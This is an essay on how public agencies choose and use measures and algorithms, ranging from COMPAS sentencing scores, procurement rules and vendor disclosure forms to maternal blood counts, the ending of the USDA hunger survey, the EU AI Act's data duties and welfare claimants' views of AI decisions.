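With so many people involved, each can assume that a question is somebody else's job. Officials may leave the choice of measure to the experts, for example, while the experts think they were hired only to build the model. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) describes how the RAND Corporation, a research institute, built a model to help New York decide which fire stations to close. Deaths and injuries were too rare to use and depended on much that firefighters could not control, so the analysts used the time a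 fire engine took to arrive. Officers timed arrivals with stopwatches, and firefighters who disliked the project fudged the figures.

Officials can also blame software for their own choices. Stanford's medical centre gave senior administrators priority over front-line staff for Covid-19 vaccines, and its personnel blamed a "very complex algorithm". The algorithm had correctly applied the rules that people there had chosen.

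### When buying software sets policy

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that the judge who sentenced him had seen his COMPAS risk score. When he asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government's lawyers conceded that the use of gender in such scores raised "a serious constitutional question". They still advised the court in 2017 not to take the case, because it was unclear how COMPAS used gender. The court declined it. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, looked for evidence that Wisconsin had discussed the question and found none. The state seems to have left the decision to the vendor.

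They attribute this to American law, which treats buying and policymaking differently. A federal agency that writes a new rule must normally publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. Contracts and internal management are exempt, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase. So when an agency buys software that contains a rule about who looks suspicious, it can adopt that rule without any of these steps.

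In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocers from accepting food stamps after software found suspicious patterns in their sales. The shops mainly served Muslim East African families. Customers had made large purchases minutes apart, often for a round number of dollars. The reporter Florangela Davila found innocent explanations. Women without cars shopped in groups of two or three, families bought a whole goat to freeze, and people ordered meat by price rather than weight. These explanations don't prove that every shop was honest, but they make the patterns weak evidence of fraud in these shops. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that choosing between one model for all shoppers and separate models for different communities is a policy decision.

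A default setting can matter just as much. By default, Amazon's face-recognition software reported any match with at least 80 per cent confidence. The American Civil Liberties Union found that, at this setting, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrests. Amazon's guide recommended 99 per cent for many police uses. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones, so a police force that keeps the default lets Amazon choose the balance between these errors.

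Many agencies are unable to explain their software. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public records requests about six programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how developers had built it. Outsiders later audited the county's screening tool.

Treating every purchase as policy would be slow, and some software is internal, such as a system that protects an agency's network. The boundary can be hard to draw. A New York City task force set up in 2018 spent months failing to agree on which systems to examine, and discussed whether a spreadsheet counted. Mulligan and Bamberger would apply the fuller procedures to design choices that limit an agency's later discretion or settle a question of values. They also recommend "contestable design", software that shows staff such choices and lets them intervene. They suggest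 that agencies get technical help from central government teams such as 18F, which the federal government closed in March 2025.

Residents sometimes discover a purchase in time to change it. Few people noticed in 2010 when Oakland's city council approved a surveillance centre for the port, paid for with federal anti-terrorism money. When officials sought a second grant in 2013 for a major expansion, campaigners investigated and a routine budget discussion revealed the full plan. The council scaled the centre back and created a citizens' body, later made permanent, to advise on surveillance technology. But budget reviews will miss software that costs the city little or nothing, and Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government* warns that some AI proposals may bypass the usual bidding process.

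### What vendors disclose when governments ask

An agency can ask the vendor how its product works. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public bodies, has written a form for this with 23 open-ended questions, and hundreds of vendors have used it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed forms from 1 to 3 on several subjects and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

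Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying what they showed. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results. Another form claimed 90 per cent accuracy in internal testing but did not describe the test, so a city could not tell whether the figure would hold for its own residents.

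The interviews suggest several reasons. Some vendors treated the form as advertising because the coalition publishes many of the answers in a searchable list. They also feared that competitors would use public records requests to get technical details. Many had built their products on another company's language model and did not know what data that model was trained on.

A low score means a buyer could learn little from the form, and the product itself may still be good. The researchers, who also volunteered with the coalition, recommend using the forms to start a conversation and independent audits and trials to assess the product. An agency could also make fuller answers a condition of the contract and keep some of them confidential. Confidentiality would reduce vendors' fear of competitors, but the public would still not see those answers.

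### Counting units of blood

Sometimes professionals inside a public service design a new measure because the old one misses a harm. The American maternity campaigners whom Pine and Liboiron studied wanted hospitals to pay more attention to women who nearly die in childbirth, who are about 50 times as common as those who die. A hospital with one death every five years might have ten near-deaths a year, enough to show whether its care is improving.

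In 2008 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposed finding these cases from 25 diagnosis and procedure codes and facts such as the length of the hospital stay. A state-funded group that works to improve hospital care chose to count women who received four or more units of blood, and how many units each received.

Severe bleeding is the leading preventable cause of these deaths, so the measure had a medical basis. It was also meant to persuade, because hospital staff already associate transfusions with dire emergencies, and blood is expensive and scarce. The figures had to come from the blood banks, so maternity wards would need to work with the departments that had taken their emergencies least seriously.

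The measure also changed how staff worked. Some hospitals where staff had estimated blood loss by eye added a calculator to their patient records. It subtracts the dry weight of sheets, towels and gauze from their soaked weight, so a towel that weighs 100 grams dry and 350 grams soaked adds 250 grams to the patient's recorded blood loss.

Counting only women who receive four or more units of blood misses those who nearly die of an infection or very high blood pressure without a transfusion. A hospital could also improve its figures by stopping at three units. In 2016, two American doctors' organisations, one for obstetricians and one for specialists in high-risk pregnancy, recommended that hospitals review every case in which a woman receives at least four units or is admitted to intensive care. Reviewing intensive care admissions includes many of the women whom a count of blood would miss.

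### Sewage in London's water

Pine and Liboiron's other case is from Victorian London, where cholera had killed more than 43,000 people since 1831. Experts commonly judged water safe if the supplier had filtered it. The chemist Edward Frankland disagreed, because nobody yet understood germs well, and a few might survive the filter and not appear in the sample a chemist tested.

In 1867 he introduced a measure called "previous sewage contamination", which treated the amount of nitrogen compounds in water as a sign of the organic matter it had once contained. He reckoned that average London sewage contained 10 parts of such nitrogen in 100,000. Water with 0.3 parts more than rain could explain therefore scored 3,000, as if 3 per cent of it had once been sewage.

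Filtering barely changed the score, as Frankland intended. He served on royal commissions and could put the measure into the water reports that Londoners received. He hoped they would be disgusted enough to demand an end to dumping sewage in rivers.

But nitrogen can also come from peat and other harmless sources, and chemists could not tell which source it came from. Frankland called the distinction "hygienically irrelevant", since any organic matter might have carried germs. His precaution was defensible when a mistake could start an epidemic, but calling all the nitrogen sewage was still misleading. A water company that improved its filters also got no credit for it.

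The measure did not stop the dumping, and it fell out of use as scientists learned to detect dangerous water more directly and cholera became rarer. A modern water report may list nitrates, but it has no row for whether the water once contained sewage.

Pine and Liboiron call both measures "charismatic" because people already fear blood and feces. They argue that every measure contains values and that experts should use this openly for good ends. The blood measure seems easier to defend because each case in it is a woman who received a transfusion, whereas a stream could get a high sewage score because it ran through a bog.

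### Counting killings of women

People outside government also produce their own figures. María Salguero, a Mexican geophysicist, has mapped killings of women since 2016, mostly from news reports. She records details such as each victim's name, age, cause of death and relationship to the killer. Mexican law treats feminicide, the killing of a woman for reasons of gender, as a separate crime. Signs of it include sexual violence and earlier threats, and prosecutors decide whether a case fits. According to official figures cited by Amnesty International, 3,723 women died violently in Mexico in 2020, and prosecutors investigated 940 of the deaths as feminicides.

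Salguero's records let others question that classification case by case, which they cannot do with a yearly total. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein report in *Data Feminism* (2020) that Salguero has helped families look for missing relatives and has testified to Mexico's Congress. D'Ignazio has since worked with activists in several countries on software that searches the news for likely cases, so the activists spend fewer hours reading about murders.

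A count based on the news misses killings that no journalist reports, and these may be most common in poor or remote places. Newspapers may also describe a murdered transgender woman as a man. Comparing the activists' list with the official one would probably underestimate the missing deaths, because crime reporters get many of their stories from the police, so both lists may omit the same deaths.

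### The risks of being counted

Salguero publishes the names of the dead so that people will remember them, but living people may have good reasons to stay out of a database. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office combined its own files with school and child-welfare records to list pupils it thought likely to "fall into a life of crime". The schools had collected their data to help those pupils. Levy and colleagues point out that the same record can bring people both services and surveillance, and that people missing from the data may be rich enough to avoid public agencies or too marginalised to get their attention.

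The most developed response to this problem is Indigenous data sovereignty, the position that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about their members, lands and cultures. In one case behind it, members of the Havasupai tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to Arizona State University researchers from 1990 for what they understood to be research on diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. The research on origins contradicted the tribe's own account. In 2010 the university agreed to return the samples and pay a total of $700,000 to 41 members.

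Privacy law mostly protects individuals, while supporters of data sovereignty also worry about harm to groups. Suppose a health agency publishes anonymous figures showing that a village of 400 people has a high rate of treatment for alcoholism. Nobody can identify a patient, but an employer may now distrust every applicant from the village. Removing names does not prevent this harm, and one resident cannot consent on behalf of the others.

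In 1998, First Nations organisations in Canada set out four principles for their data: ownership, control, access and possession. Possession means that a community physically holds its data, which makes the other three principles easier to enforce. First Nations also began their own health survey after the federal government left people on reserves out of several large national surveys in the 1990s.

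The position does not settle who speaks for a people. A member who lives in a distant city may have little say in what the leadership does with her data, and leaders could withhold figures that embarrass them. Governments can do the same, so these risks are a reason to set rules within the community rather than leave control with the state. Incomplete data can also hurt a community financially. The 2020 census undercounted people on reservations, and communities that are undercounted can lose federal money.

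### Ending a national survey of hunger

A government can also stop producing a figure. For about thirty years, the USDA had used a yearly survey of some 40,000 households to report how many American households struggled to afford enough food. Interviewers asked up to 18 questions, such as whether the family had worried that its food would run out, and the USDA counted a household as food insecure if it gave three or more positive answers.

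USDA announced on 20 September 2025 that it would end the reports, calling them "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous" (USDA, 2025). It said that the Clinton administration had created the study to support a larger food stamp programme, and that food insecurity had hardly changed although spending on the programme rose by more than 87 per cent between 2019 and 2023.

The consumer group CSPI replied that no other dataset could replace the survey. Kyle Ross, a policy analyst quoted in HealthDay's *USDA Ends Annual Reports Tracking Hunger in America*, rejected the word "redundant" because the survey was the official source of these statistics. USAFacts was more sympathetic to merging overlapping surveys in its *Statement on USDA's Termination of the Food Security Survey* (2025), but it criticised the department for acting alone and called for a review that would consult the people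 who use and supply the data.

The department's strongest point is that a large rise in spending should have had some visible effect. But food insecurity did rise over those years, from 10.5 per cent of households in 2019 to 13.5 per cent in 2023. The programme may have worked badly, or it may have kept food prices and the end of pandemic aid from pushing the figure even higher. The survey alone can't show which is true, but without it neither side can show whether hunger is rising. The last figures, for 2024, came out that December and showed about one household in seven was food insecure.

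### What European law requires of training data

An agency may break no law by dropping a survey, but under Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers of high-risk systems will have to account for their data. These systems include those that public bodies use to decide who gets essential benefits. Developers must examine where the data came from, why they were first collected, how staff labelled and cleaned them, and what is missing. They must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and set out their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, a duty that concerns construct validity almost directly.

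These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original Act gave systems that public authorities were already using until August 2030 to comply.

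A welfare model like Amsterdam's would probably fall under Article 10. Australia's Robodebt formula probably would not, even if a European government used it. The formula caused harm, but it only divided a year's income by 26, and the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 10 also leaves the choice of label largely to the developer. A county could document that its model predicts removals to foster care, check the records for errors and still use removal as a stand-in for danger.

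### Registers and the right to correct a record

People can challenge a system only if they know it exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and other governments have followed. The British government made it compulsory in 2024 for central departments to publish records of their algorithms, but a parliamentary committee found that only 33 records were public by January 2025. The AI Act will add a European database of high-risk systems, but entries on policing and migration will be in a section closed to the public.

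Agencies write their own entries in algorithm registers, so the entries can be as flattering as vendors' answers on a form. Amsterdam's entry for its abandoned fraud model is an example. Journalists and lawyers can use an entry to work out what to ask for, but a claimant can't learn from it whether the model flagged her.

To challenge how she has been recorded, a person needs a right to see her own data. Under the GDPR, people in the EU can obtain a copy of their records, have mistakes corrected and add a statement to an incomplete entry. The right to correction can apply to the category a person is placed in as well as to facts. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Iranian refugee, a transgender man whom Hungary's asylum register listed as female. It held that Hungary had to correct an inaccurate entry about gender identity and could not demand proof of surgery.

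Opinions are harder to correct. In 2017 the same court ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, but that the right to correction does not let the candidate change wrong answers afterwards. A Rotterdam claimant could probably have seen a caseworker's remark that he had no desire to achieve results and added a reply, but the fraud model would not have used the words of either.

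In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents ask federal agencies to amend their records. It doesn't cover state and local agencies, which run most child-welfare and police systems. On both sides of the Atlantic, such rights let people correct their own entries but not the algorithm's label, weights or cut-off. They also don't help people who have no record. A court can sometimes go further, as in South Africa, where a judge struck down the rules behind the database checks.

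### What benefit claimants want

Governments could also ask the people they score before choosing a system. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two studies, participants used a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI) to choose between a public servant and an AI program that was faster but wrongly refused more claims. Some answered for themselves, while others guessed how the other group would answer.

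| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Extra wrong refusals that people accepted per week saved | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| Claimants' support for AI, compared with other people's | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Other people's guess of claimants' support | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guess of other people's support | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low |

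The last British figure is small enough that it could be due to chance. British non-claimants guessed wrongly even though the researchers paid them 3 pence for each answer within 5 points of the truth. Knowing a claimant or having claimed another benefit did not clearly make their guesses more accurate. A third study, with 800 Americans, found that claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while both groups gave accuracy similar weight.

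The researchers told some British participants that claimants could appeal to a human official. The participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. The Max Planck Society's press summary, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), mentions a slight increase in trust. It is understandable that the promise of an appeal changed little, because an appeal comes after a wrongful refusal, when a family may already have missed a month's rent.

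A difference of 6 points on a scale of 100 is modest, and the choices were hypothetical. The studies support asking claimants separately, because claimants make up only about a fifth of a representative sample and the average will mostly reflect everyone else. The studies do not show what claimants think an agency should record about them, since the questions covered only speed and wrong refusals.

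Asking people about general aims may not be enough either. In 2017 Boston's public schools held a competition for an algorithm to plan bus routes and school starting times. Officials had asked families what they wanted, and the winning team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology met the stated goals, which included sharing convenient starting times more fairly between richer and poorer families. The new timetable still caused such anger that the district partly abandoned it. Levy and colleagues cite Ellen Goodman's explanation that the district had discussed its aims, but not the model, with the public. Families could not weigh fairer starting times against the disruption, or adjust the balance between them.
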